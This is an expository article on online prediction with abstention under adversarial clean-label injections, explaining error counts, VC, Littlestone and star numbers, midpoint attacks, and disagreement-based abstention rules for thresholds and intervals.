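# Abstaining to withstand chosen inputs in online prediction

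## What is the prediction task, and which errors count?

Online prediction, also called sequential prediction, is a branch of machine learning theory about programs that label inputs one at a time and usually see the correct label for each input before the next one arrives. For example, a spam filter marks each incoming message as spam or not, and the user corrects it when it is wrong. Theorists call the program the learner and judge it by how many errors it makes over a long run.

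That number depends heavily on where the inputs come from. If every input is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, simple learners do well, because a rule that fits the past will mostly fit the future. If an attacker picks every input, no learner can do well on some very simple tasks. In many real streams, most inputs are ordinary and an attacker plants the rest.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model of this mixture. The attacker may insert any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner may abstain, which means declining to give a label, and is not penalized for abstaining on an inserted input. The motivating examples are a doctor facing symptoms that fit no disease the doctor knows, and a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver in unfamiliar weather. In both cases,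 abstaining is safer than giving a wrong answer. The researchers asked whether a learner that may abstain when unsure can make about as few errors as it would with no attacker. It was not obvious in advance whether the answer would be closer to the easy extreme or the hopeless one.

### One round, step by step

Before the first round the attacker fixes two things. One is the clean distribution, which is the source of the ordinary inputs. The other is the target, the rule that gives every input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner does not know the target. Then come T rounds, where T is the horizon. In the layout of Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, each round has four steps:

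1. The attacker decides whether to inject.
2. If the attacker does not inject, the round's input is a fresh, independent draw from the clean distribution (a clean input). If the attacker does, it picks any input at all (an injected input).
3. The learner sees the input, without any sign of where it came from, and answers 0, answers 1 or abstains.
4. The correct label appears. It is the target's label, for clean and injected inputs alike.

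The attacker has to commit in step 1, before that round's clean input is drawn. So it cannot look at a clean input and replace it for being too informative to the learner. It can use up rounds, but it cannot control what a clean round contains. The clean inputs that do arrive are still a fair sample of the clean distribution, however many injections surround them, and the guarantees for learners in this model depend on this.

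Step 4 also restricts the attacker. An injected input may be bizarre or carefully chosen, but its label must be correct, which the literature calls a clean-label attack. The input can still do harm in two ways because, as Goel and colleagues point out, every round is both a test and a training example. The input is hard to label when it arrives, and it then joins the history that the learner uses to make later predictions. A history with many chosen inputs gives a distorted picture of what ordinary inputs look like, even when every label in it is correct.

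### The two error counts

Write $y_t$ for the correct label in round $t$ and $\hat y_t$ for the learner's answer, with $\bot$ standing for an abstention. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the attacker injected in round $t$ and 0 if the input was clean. The model has two counts:

$$\text{mistakes} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_t = 1 - y_t\right]$$

$$\text{charged abstentions} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[c_t = 0 \text{ and } \hat y_t = \bot\right]$$

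A bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and $1 - y_t$ is the wrong label in round $t$. A wrong label therefore counts as one error, whether the input was clean or injected. An abstention counts as one error on a clean input and none on an injected one. A correct label never counts as an error, so labelling an injected input correctly is as good as abstaining on it, and the learner does not have to detect injections.

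Results in this area usually bound the expected counts, averaging over the clean draws and any coin flips by the learner or the attacker. Some authors add the two counts together, while others keep them separate because a learner can often make fewer mistakes by accepting more charged abstentions, or the reverse. Edelman and Goel (2026) explain in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that abstaining is safe on an injected input but counts against the learner on a clean one, and the learner cannot tell which kind it has received.

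Heinzler (2025) explains in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that abstentions on clean inputs count as errors because a learner could otherwise abstain in every round and finish with zero error.

Abstentions on injected inputs carry no penalty because the model doesn't limit how many inputs the attacker can inject. Suppose every abstention instead carried a small fixed penalty, as in an older model due to Chow that *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) uses for contrast. With a penalty of 0.01, an attacker who injected inputs in half of 1,000,000 rounds could cause a total penalty of 5,000 for a learner that only abstained on them, and this total would double if the number of rounds doubled. Removing the penalty for those abstentions eliminates this term, so a guarantee can hold however many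 inputs the attacker injects. Work on corrupted data more commonly limits the attacker, either to a small fraction of the data or to particular kinds of perturbation.

Whether a penalty of exactly zero for abstaining on an attacker's inputs is realistic depends on the application. Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation, where an abstention could trigger a conservative default or a human review, but reviewers have to be paid even when an attacker sent the post. Blanchard and colleagues give an example that fits better, in which a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. Abstaining means waiting for the condition to resolve, which on an attacker's inputs makes the machine no slower than one that never guesses.

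The learner has to limit the abstentions that count as errors, but it can't tally them because it never learns $c_t$, even afterwards. It can tally its mistakes, because a label follows every answer. Heinzler considers a variant in which each abstention reveals the input's origin. The learner could then abstain until it had collected $n$ inputs it knew to be clean and use them to estimate the clean distribution, at the expense of $n$ abstention errors. This isn't possible in the actual model, where abstaining doesn't reveal the origin.

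### Version spaces and VC dimension

The learner does not start from nothing. It knows a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a set of labelling rules that contains the target. What it has learned by the end of round $t$ is the version space, the set of rules that agree with every label so far:

$$V_t = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : h(x_s) = y_s \text{ for every } s \le t\}$$

Here $x_s$ is the input in round $s$. If the learner misses or ignores some labels, only the labels it uses count. Since all labels are correct, the target stays in the version space, and the labels on injected inputs rule out only wrong hypotheses, just as those on clean inputs do.

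The simplest useful class consists of thresholds on a line. The rule $h_a$ gives label 1 to every $x \ge a$ and label 0 to every $x < a$. If the learner has seen 0.3 with label 0 and 0.8 with label 1, the version space contains the thresholds above 0.3 and up to 0.8. All of these rules give label 0 to an input of 0.2, but some give label 0 to 0.5 and others give it label 1.

A class shatters a set of $k$ inputs if it can label them in all $2^k$ possible ways. The size of the largest set that a class shatters is its VC dimension, the standard measure of how rich the class is. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began developing the theory in the 1960s. To prove that a class has VC dimension $d$, one has to find a set of $d$ inputs that it shatters and show that it shatters no set of $d+1$.

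Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter the single input 0, because the threshold at $-1$ labels it 1 and the threshold at 1 labels it 0 (Sutherland, 2025, *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*). They cannot shatter any two inputs, because a threshold that labels the smaller input 1 also labels the larger one 1.

Intervals, which give label 1 inside some stretch of the line and 0 outside it, have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two given inputs, either one alone, or neither. Wu (2019) notes in *Lecture 5* that three inputs cannot be labelled 1, 0, 1 in order, since an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

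The same kind of argument gives a VC dimension of 4 for rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, and $p+1$ for linear rules in $p$ dimensions, which split the space with a flat boundary. Wu observes that, for every $k$, rules that label any convex region of the plane shatter some set of $k$ points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

When all inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. When an attacker chooses every input, the relevant measure is instead the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the attacker can force on the best learner that never abstains. This number is infinite even for thresholds. A main question about the abstention model is whether the errors can still be bounded in terms of VC dimension when an attacker adds inputs to the random draws.

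### Three choices that change the problem

The protocol leaves three things open, and the achievable error counts depend on all of them.

The learner may or may not know the clean distribution, and knowing it is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel note that the 2023 algorithm for this case relies on exact answers to questions about the distribution, and that naively estimating those answers from samples would take a number of samples on the order of $T$ raised to a multiple of $d$. Even a learner that knows the clean distribution must learn the target.

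The attacker may be oblivious or adaptive. An oblivious attacker may know how the learner works, but it fixes all its injected inputs and their rounds before the first round. An adaptive attacker chooses each injection based on the earlier inputs and the learner's earlier answers, but it must still decide whether to inject in a round before it sees that round's clean draw.

Feedback may be full or censored. Under full feedback, the learner sees the correct label after every round, as in step 4 above. Under censored feedback, it sees the label only when it answers, not when it abstains.

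### Eight rounds by hand

Suppose the possible thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the true threshold is 0.6, and clean inputs are drawn uniformly from the same interval. Feedback is full and the attacker is adaptive. Two learners face the same eight inputs. The first always answers, using the midpoint of the thresholds still possible as its cut-off. It answers 1 at or above the cut-off and 0 below it. The second answers only if all the remaining thresholds agree on the label, and otherwise abstains.

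| Round | Thresholds still possible | Input | Source | Correct label | Always answers | Sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | clean | 0 | 0 | abstains (charged) |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.8 | clean | 1 | 1 | abstains (charged) |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.57 | injected | 0 | 1 (mistake) | abstains (free) |
| 4 | 0.57 to 0.8 | 0.1 | clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.57 to 0.8 | 0.65 | injected | 1 | 0 (mistake) | abstains (free) |
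| 6 | 0.57 to 0.65 | 0.605 | injected | 1 | 0 (mistake) | abstains (free) |
| 7 | 0.57 to 0.605 | 0.9 | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.57 to 0.605 | 0.59 | injected | 0 | 1 (mistake) | abstains (free) |

The always-answering learner makes four mistakes, all on injected inputs, for a total of 4. The abstaining learner makes no mistakes, but two of its six abstentions count toward its total, which is 2. Abstaining in every round would have given a total of 4, one for each clean input.

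The abstaining learner cannot compute its total of 2 from the inputs and labels it receives. It abstained on six of the eight inputs, and the same inputs and labels would have produced a total of 6 if all six had been clean and 0 if all six had been injected.

Knowing the clean distribution would give the learner some useful information, though. Before round 8, the thresholds that are still possible span only 0.035 of the line, so a clean input has a 3.5% chance of landing among them. A learner that abstained only in that gap would rarely abstain on clean rounds, and an input that falls there is suspicious.

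This learner would do badly under censored feedback. It would abstain in round 1 and see no label, so every threshold would still be possible in round 2, and the same would happen in each later round. It would abstain in all eight rounds, and the four abstentions on clean inputs would count as errors. Under censored feedback, a learner therefore has to risk an answer sometimes while it is still unsure.

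The learner that always answers can still be made to err after round 8. The attacker has been injecting points between the learner's current cut-off and 0.6. The cut-off is now 0.5975, so the attacker can inject a point at 0.599 and cause a fifth mistake.

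## Why does a learner fail if it must answer or pay for every abstention?

The always-answering learner in the eight-round example placed its cut-off at the midpoint, but any other choice would also have failed. If a learner must label every input, an attacker can make it err at a constant rate throughout, even on a class as simple as thresholds. Letting the learner abstain with a fixed penalty each time doesn't solve this problem.

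Thresholds are easy to learn without an attacker. If every input is clean and the learner answers with any threshold that agrees with the labels so far, it can err only when the new input falls between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1, because the remaining thresholds agree everywhere else. If the newest of $t$ inputs lands in that gap, it becomes the largest 0 or the smallest 1 among all $t$. Clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the chance of this is at most $2/t$. Summing over $T$ rounds gives a bound of roughly $2 \ln T$ expected mistakes, which is fewer than 30 in a million rounds.

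### The midpoint attack

The model allows the attacker to choose every input. Suppose it draws the target threshold uniformly between 0 and 1, and in each round asks about the midpoint of the interval where the target could still be. The first input is 0.5. If its label is 1, the target is at or below 0.5, so the next input is 0.25; otherwise the next input is 0.75.

The target is equally likely to lie in either half of the remaining interval, so each label is a fair coin flip, independent of the earlier labels. Any learner therefore errs with probability 1/2 in every round and makes $T/2$ mistakes on average. Since this average is taken over targets, at least one fixed target causes the learner at least $T/2$ expected mistakes. A deterministic learner does even worse, because the attacker can predict all its answers and pick a target that makes every one of them wrong.

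The attacker doesn't need to watch the learner to do this. The target determines the whole list of midpoints, so an oblivious attacker can write the list down before the first round.

The threshold example also applies to other classes. Goel and colleagues cite a known result that an attacker can force a linear number of mistakes on a learner that never abstains exactly when the class contains threshold problems of unbounded size. Intervals and linear rules both contain such problems. For example, an interval whose right end lies beyond all the inputs acts as a threshold.

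### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

A mistake tree is a plan for this kind of attack. The root holds the first input, and its two branches, labeled 0 and 1, each lead to the input the attacker will show next. A class shatters a tree of depth $k$ if, for each of the $2^k$ paths from root to leaf, some hypothesis in the class matches every label on that path.

For thresholds, one tree of depth 2 has 0.5 at the root, 0.25 below the branch for label 1, and 0.75 below the branch for label 0. The thresholds 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 match its four paths. The attacker shows the input at the root, follows the branch that contradicts the learner's answer, and repeats. After $k$ rounds the learner has made $k$ mistakes, and some hypothesis still agrees with every label.

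The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one. It is never smaller than the VC dimension, because a shattered set of $d$ inputs becomes a shattered tree of depth $d$ when every node at a given level holds the same input. It can be much larger, because in a tree the second input may depend on the first label. For example, thresholds on the real line shatter trees of every depth, even though they can't shatter any set of two inputs.

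Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, proved for finite classes that this number is exactly the optimal mistake bound for a deterministic learner that always answers. The tree attack shows that no such learner can do better. Littlestone gave a learner that achieves the bound. For each new input, it compares the hypotheses that would remain after label 0 with those that would remain after label 1, and answers with the label whose remaining hypotheses shatter the deeper tree. Suppose the version space shatters trees of depth $k$ and no deeper. The two sets of remaining hypotheses can't both shatter a tree of depth $k$, since joining those trees under the new input would make one of depth $k+1$. So each wrong answer reduces the dimension of the version space, which can happen at most $k$ times. Randomizing reduces the number of mistakes by at most half,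 because an attacker that picks branches by coin flips still causes $k/2$ on average.

The Littlestone dimension is infinite for real-valued thresholds, but finite for thresholds stored on a computer, because they have finite precision. Suppose the threshold can take $2^{32}$ values. A learner that answers with the majority of the version space removes at least half of it with every mistake, so it makes at most 32 mistakes. An adversary that keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining values can force any learner to make 32, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly 32, however long the stream is. Always answering is therefore a good policy for a single threshold stored in 32 bits. For rules with $p$ such parameters, the same majority argument gives a weaker guarantee of at most $32p$ mistakes, so whether abstention is useful in practice depends on the size of the class.

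### A fixed price for abstaining

Suppose now that the learner may abstain but pays $c$ each time, and pays 1 for a mistake. Against the midpoint attack with a random target, answering costs 1/2 on average and abstaining costs $c$. Whatever the learner chooses in each round,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}] \;\ge\; T \cdot \min(c, \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

This bound applies to every learner, including those that mix answers and abstentions. On the 32-bit grid, the attack ends after 32 rounds and causes no further loss.

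A single abstention penalty $c$ can't be low enough to make the attacker harmless and high enough to make the learner useful on clean inputs. To keep the bound from growing with the number of rounds $T$, $c$ would have to shrink like $1/T$. But then a learner could abstain on the whole stream for a total penalty of 1 and never learn anything. Goel and colleagues' model avoids this conflict by setting separate penalties for abstaining on the attacker's inputs and on clean ones.

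### What earlier models charged

Chow's fixed penalty for abstaining dates from a 1970 paper, which is the starting point for *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020). In Chow's reject rule, the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and some $c$ below 1/2 for an abstention, so the learner should abstain when even the likelier label has more than a $c$ chance of being wrong. This makes good sense for inputs that are inherently ambiguous and come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker's inputs need not be ambiguous. In the midpoint attack, every input has a definite label that the learner doesn't know yet.

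Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, went to the other extreme and made a single wrong answer fail the whole run. An attacker chooses the inputs, and the learner's score is the number of times it answers "I don't know". It sees the label only after such an answer. They were interested in programs that explore, whose own actions affect which inputs they meet next, so a guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution would be of little use.

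Their general method for a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ is to answer only when every remaining hypothesis agrees. Each "don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so there are at most $|\mathcal{H}| - 1$ of them. They illustrate it with a bar that has 20 regular patrons. One patron starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. There are more than a million possible guest lists but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 abstentions are enough.

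The bound is much worse for thresholds. An attacker can start at the top of the grid and move down one value at a time, so that each label eliminates only one threshold. On the 32-bit grid, this forces a learner that refuses to risk a mistake to abstain 4,294,967,295 times, whereas a learner that always answers makes 32 mistakes.

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum asked how much allowing a few mistakes would reduce the number of abstentions. One of their examples is the class of rules that label a single $n$-bit string 1 and all others 0. A learner that answers 0 until corrected makes one mistake, while a learner that may never err can need $2^n - 1$ abstentions.

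For a general finite class and one permitted mistake, the learner of Sayedi and colleagues counts the hypotheses that predict each label for the new input. If the minority has at least $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|}$ members, the learner abstains. The label then removes at least that many hypotheses, so this can happen at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|}$ times. Otherwise the learner answers with the majority. If that answer is wrong, only the minority remains, and the learner can finish by the method of Li and colleagues with fewer than $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|}$ further abstentions. With $k$ permitted mistakes, the same idea gives at most $(k+1)|\mathcal{H}|^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, given $k+1$ eggs and a building with $|\mathcal{H}|$ floors.

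Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact optimum for deterministic learners. They extended mistake trees with a branch for abstaining, on which the attacker decides in advance which label to reveal. Their extended Littlestone dimension is the smallest number of rounds with a mistake or an abstention that a learner can guarantee while making at most $k$ mistakes. For $n$ thresholds it equals

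$$\max\left\{t : \sum_{i=0}^{k+1} \binom{t}{i} \le n\right\}.$$

Putting $n = 2^{32}$ into this formula gives the following values.

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes plus abstentions, worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 1 | 92,681 |
| 2 | 2,953 |
| 3 | 567 |
| 7 | 62 |
| 15 | 33 |
| 32 | 32 |

The first few permitted mistakes provide most of the benefit. Near the bottom of the table, the trade-off shifts in favour of abstaining, since cutting the permitted mistakes from 32 to 15 adds only one round to the total. But Zhang and Chaudhuri note that on the real line the value is infinite for every finite number of permitted mistakes.

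Later work with a fixed loss for each abstention dropped the assumption that some hypothesis is always right. It measured regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) gave the learner $K$ experts to follow, which may also abstain. Each abstention adds a loss of $c$, and the label stays hidden after the learner abstains. Over $T$ rounds, their algorithm has regret of at most $\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T \log K}$.

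Neu and Zhivotovskiy studied an easier version in which only the learner may abstain and the label always appears. Their algorithm lowers an expert's weight after each of its mistakes and abstains more often the more evenly the weights are split. If 90% of the weight is on one label, for example, it abstains with probability 20% and otherwise gives that label. With $N$ experts its regret is at most

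$$\frac{\log N}{2(1-2c)},$$

which doesn't depend on $T$ at all. For $2^{32}$ experts and $c = 0.1$ this is about 14, while the bound of Cortes and colleagues for a million rounds is about 6,700.

An abstention penalty below 1/2 can therefore help when the class is finite. But both bounds contain the logarithm of the number of experts, which is infinite for real-valued thresholds. When the best rule makes no mistakes, regret equals total loss, and the midpoint attack makes it grow linearly for any algorithm.

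### Limiting the attacker instead

Other ways to avoid this failure are to give the learner a clean training batch or to restrict what the attacker can choose. Smoothed online learning takes the second approach. In each round the attacker picks a distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. The attacker's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the distribution's density must never exceed $1/\sigma$ times that of some fixed base distribution, where $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\sigma = 1$ the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and smaller values give the attacker more freedom.

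This stops the midpoint attack. Suppose the base distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.01$, and the undecided thresholds span only 0.0001 of the line. The attacker can then hit that gap with probability at most $0.0001/0.01$, or 1%. *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) reviews a 2020 result by Haghtalab and colleagues, who proved that finite VC dimension is enough for learning against such an attacker.

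Most early algorithms required knowledge of the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gave the first method that doesn't and still achieves regret growing more slowly than $T$ when the labels are arbitrary. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) achieves this with a simple algorithm. In each round, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the record of past losses and predicts with the hypothesis that best fits the noisy record. It doesn't require knowledge of the base distribution, $\sigma$ or $T$. For VC dimension $d$, its regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible.

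Not knowing the base distribution increases regret, and no algorithm can avoid this. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on regret for predicting real numbers under squared error. The bounds match up to logarithmic factors and are of order $\sqrt{(1/\sigma - 1)\,dT}$ over long runs. The paper compares them with an earlier bound for a known base distribution, which depends on $1/\sigma$ only logarithmically. For linear predictors in two or more dimensions, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, while with independent inputs it grows only logarithmically.

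A smoothed learner must answer in every round, but it can cope with wrong labels, which the injection model rules out. Its weakness is that the attacker must be restricted. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes smoothed learning as an approximation to independence, because the density limit applies in every round. Someone who can type any message into a spam filter has no such limit. On the 32-bit grid with a uniform base distribution, an unrestricted attacker corresponds to $\sigma = 2^{-32}$. For $d = 1$ and a million rounds, $\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ is about 65 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

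### Why a finite approximation does not rescue the learner

If the clean distribution is known, the learner can replace the infinite class with a finite list of rules such that every hypothesis rarely disagrees with some rule on the list on clean inputs. Goel and colleagues note that about $T^{O(d)}$ rules are enough. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so a learner that uses only the list can make $O(d \log T)$ mistakes and never abstain, provided some rule on the list is correct on every input.

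For thresholds with uniform clean inputs and 1,000 rounds, the list could be the thresholds at every multiple of 0.000001. The target then disagrees with the nearest threshold on the list with probability at most one in a million on each clean input, so the chance that they disagree on any clean input in the run is at most 0.1%. If one of the roughly one million thresholds on the list is right every time, majority voting over them makes at most 19 mistakes.

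An attacker can break that condition with two injections. Suppose the target threshold is 0.6000003. The attacker first injects 0.6000002, which has label 0, and every listed threshold up to 0.600000 mislabels it. The attacker then injects 0.6000004, which has label 1, and every listed threshold from 0.600001 upwards mislabels it. No rule on the list now agrees with the history, so the bound of 19 no longer applies.

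The learner could aim to match the rule on the list with the fewest errors, but then its guarantee is only relative to that rule. The attacker can make every rule on the list wrong about half the time by staying between 0.600000 and 0.600001 and asking midpoint questions there. Such a list works against a smoothed attacker with a known base distribution, because that attacker can't put much probability on a region that small, whereas an attacker who injects exact inputs can put all of it there.

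A finer list only shrinks the gap in which the attacker works. The shortcut fails at every resolution because a learner that never abstains is open to the midpoint attack, no matter how much it knows about the clean distribution. The learner has to use that knowledge to decide when to abstain.

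## How far does abstaining whenever unsure get the learner?

The simplest policy is to abstain whenever the labels seen so far don't determine the answer, as the abstaining learner did in the eight-round example. For thresholds, a learner following this policy makes at most about 29 charged abstentions on average in a million rounds, however many inputs the attacker injects. For intervals, it can abstain on nearly every clean input, even with no attacker.

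The inputs whose labels are still open make up the disagreement region of the version space $V$:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some } h, g \in V\}$$

Outside the disagreement region, every remaining hypothesis gives the same label, which is correct because the target is one of those hypotheses. A learner that follows the disagreement rule, answering only outside the region, therefore never gives a wrong label. Its only errors are the abstentions that count against it. The rule can be applied without knowing the clean distribution.

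### The bound for thresholds

For thresholds, the disagreement region is the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1. This is the same gap in which a learner that always answers can err on clean inputs, so with no attacker the earlier bound carries over, with abstentions in place of mistakes. At most two of the first $n$ clean inputs lie next to the boundary, and the newest is one of them with probability at most $2/n$. The property behind this step, that clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, is called exchangeability. Adding up the chances gives

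$$\mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{T} \frac{2}{n} \;\le\; 2(1 + \ln T).$$

For a million rounds the sum is 28.8.

Goel and colleagues give the chance for the $n$-th clean input as $1/n$, which is too small. Heinzler gives the correct value, $2/n$. For example, with uniform clean inputs and a threshold of 0.6, the gap left by 99 clean inputs has an average width of almost exactly 0.02, or $2/100$.

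### Why injections don't raise the count

Correctly labelled injections only remove wrong hypotheses, and removing hypotheses never enlarges the disagreement region. So any clean input in the region computed from the full history would also be in the region computed from the clean inputs alone. Injections can lower the number of abstentions that count against the learner but never raise it. In the eight-round example, the injected inputs 0.57 and 0.65 narrowed the gap from 0.5 to 0.08, and the learner's abstentions on them did not count.

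This also holds for an adaptive attacker. We can treat the clean inputs as drawn in advance and kept hidden. The attacker decides when the learner gets the next one, but it can't look ahead, skip any or reorder them. The $n$-th clean input is therefore always the $n$-th draw, and the argument above involves only the first $n$ draws.

The bound would fail if the attacker could see each clean draw before deciding whether to inject. Suppose again that clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.6. The lower edge of the gap is the largest input labeled 0 so far, and it starts at 0. The attacker lets a draw through only if it lies at most 0.001 above this edge, and otherwise replaces it with the uninformative input 0. About one draw in 1,000 qualifies, so about 1,000 clean inputs get through in a million rounds. Each one raises the edge by 0.0005 on average, so the edge finishes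 near 0.5, still below the threshold. The learner abstains on all of these inputs, so about 1,000 abstentions count against it instead of 29.

The proof uses only the random order of the clean inputs, not their independence. Blanchard and colleagues use the same observation to extend one of their guarantees to a setting where the attacker also picks the clean inputs and only their order is random. The threshold bound extends to this setting in the same way.

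### An older rule with a new price

Li and colleagues' method for finite classes follows the same rule, and on the 32-bit grid an attacker could force it to abstain more than four billion times. An attacker can still force those abstentions here, but they happen on injected inputs, so the learner isn't penalized for them.

The rule dates back at least to *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988), which applied it to a program that learns a complicated concept, such as the definition of a dependent in US tax law, in a series of lessons. The program first learns simple parts, such as "my child or my parent", and then builds later parts from them. Since an error in an early part could cause errors in later ones, the program keeps every formula that fits the examples of each part. In later lessons it uses an example only if all the formulas for each earlier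 part agree on it.

Rivest and Sloan call a program reliable if it never gives a wrong yes or no. A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require the program to be useful, meaning it rarely gives that answer on inputs from the distribution it learned from.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how many inputs a learner can answer if it must be certain never to err, a task now known as perfect selective classification. They proved that no such learner can answer more often than the disagreement rule does. Inside the disagreement region, two hypotheses that fit the whole history give different labels, and either could be the target, so any answer could be wrong. A learner can abstain less often than the disagreement rule only by accepting some mistakes.

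El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed how to apply the rule to linear classifiers without listing the infinitely many hypotheses in the version space. The learner adds the new input to its history with label 0 and uses a standard computation to check whether a flat boundary can separate the 0s from the 1s. It repeats the check with label 1 instead, and abstains if both checks succeed.

### The star number

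The argument for thresholds also applies to other classes. Among $n$ clean inputs, the other $n-1$ and their labels do not determine the label of $x_i$ if some hypothesis $h_i$ agrees with the target on all of them but disagrees with it on $x_i$. The number of abstentions depends on how many of the $n$ inputs can have undetermined labels at once.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define the star number as the largest $s$ for which there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_s$ and hypotheses $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_s$ such that each $h_i$ with $i \ge 1$ differs from $h_0$ on $x_i$ and on none of the other listed inputs. Such a set of inputs is a star set. If star sets can be arbitrarily large, the star number is infinite.

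With the target as $h_0$, at most $s$ of the $n$ clean inputs can have open labels, so the newest is one of them with probability at most $s/n$. The expected number of charged abstentions is then at most $s(1 + \ln T)$. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved a version that also covers unlucky samples. After $m$ clean inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that the next one lands in the disagreement region is at most

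$$\frac{21s + 16\ln(3/\delta)}{m}.$$

Thresholds have a star number of 2, so by Hanneke's bound, with 99% confidence, a learner that has seen 10,000 clean inputs has at most a 1.3% chance of abstaining on the next one.

If the star number is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. Take a million inputs that form a star set, let $h_0$ be the target, and let the clean distribution be uniform over these inputs. When $x_i$ first appears, $h_i$ still fits everything the learner has seen, so the learner abstains. In a million clean rounds, an average of about 632,000 inputs appear at least once, and each causes a charged abstention. Over the same number of rounds, the share of abstentions approaches 100% as the star set grows. A class with an infinite star number has star sets of every size, so no bound that grows more slowly than $T$ can cover all clean distributions. Goel and colleagues, crediting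 Hanneke, state that the disagreement rule has a sublinear bound for every clean distribution exactly when the star number is finite.

The star number is at least the VC dimension, because every shattered set is a star set, but it can be much larger. Hanneke and Yang calculate that it is infinite for intervals, for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and for linear rules in two or more dimensions. For intervals, let $h_0$ be an interval that contains none of the chosen inputs, and let each $h_i$ be an interval that contains $x_i$ and no other chosen input. For linear rules in the plane, the inputs can be points on a circle, since a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

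Hanneke and Yang also consider intervals of width at least $w$, with inputs between 0 and 1. The star number is then between $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor$ and $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor + 2$, which is 20 to 22 when $w = 0.1$ and 2,000 to 2,002 when $w = 0.001$. The VC dimension is 2 in both cases. The disagreement rule does worse when very small exceptions are possible, which VC dimension doesn't measure.

An infinite star number rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but the abstention rule may still do well on a particular one. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers, when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions, the share of inputs on which the rule abstains shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. An attacker can't undo this, since correctly labelled injections only shrink the disagreement region. But if the clean distribution is unknown, there is no way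 to tell in advance whether it is a favourable one.

### A second interval that rarely appears

Goel and colleagues illustrate the failure with unions of intervals. Suppose the learner knows that the inputs labelled 1 form at most two intervals, and that clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The true intervals run from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.9 to 0.9000001. A clean input lands in the second interval with probability one in ten million, so there is about a 90% chance that none does in a million clean rounds.

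The second interval could be anywhere until the learner sees it. A new input at 0.7 might lie in it, even if thousands of inputs nearby have label 0. The learner can't be sure of a new input at 0.35 either, because what looks like one interval from 0.2 to 0.5 could be two intervals with a tiny gap at 0.35. Every new input is in the disagreement region, so the learner abstains on all of them and makes a million charged abstentions.

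The attacker does not contribute to this failure. Injecting an input from the second interval would help the learner, because the learner would then know roughly where both intervals are and could answer almost everywhere.

### Answering between matching neighbours

Goel and colleagues propose a better rule for unions of at most $k$ intervals. The learner looks at the nearest previously seen input on each side of the new one. If their labels match, it predicts that label. Otherwise it abstains. To cover the ends of the line, it can treat everything beyond the range of possible inputs as labelled 0. If an input repeats, the learner gives the label it saw before.

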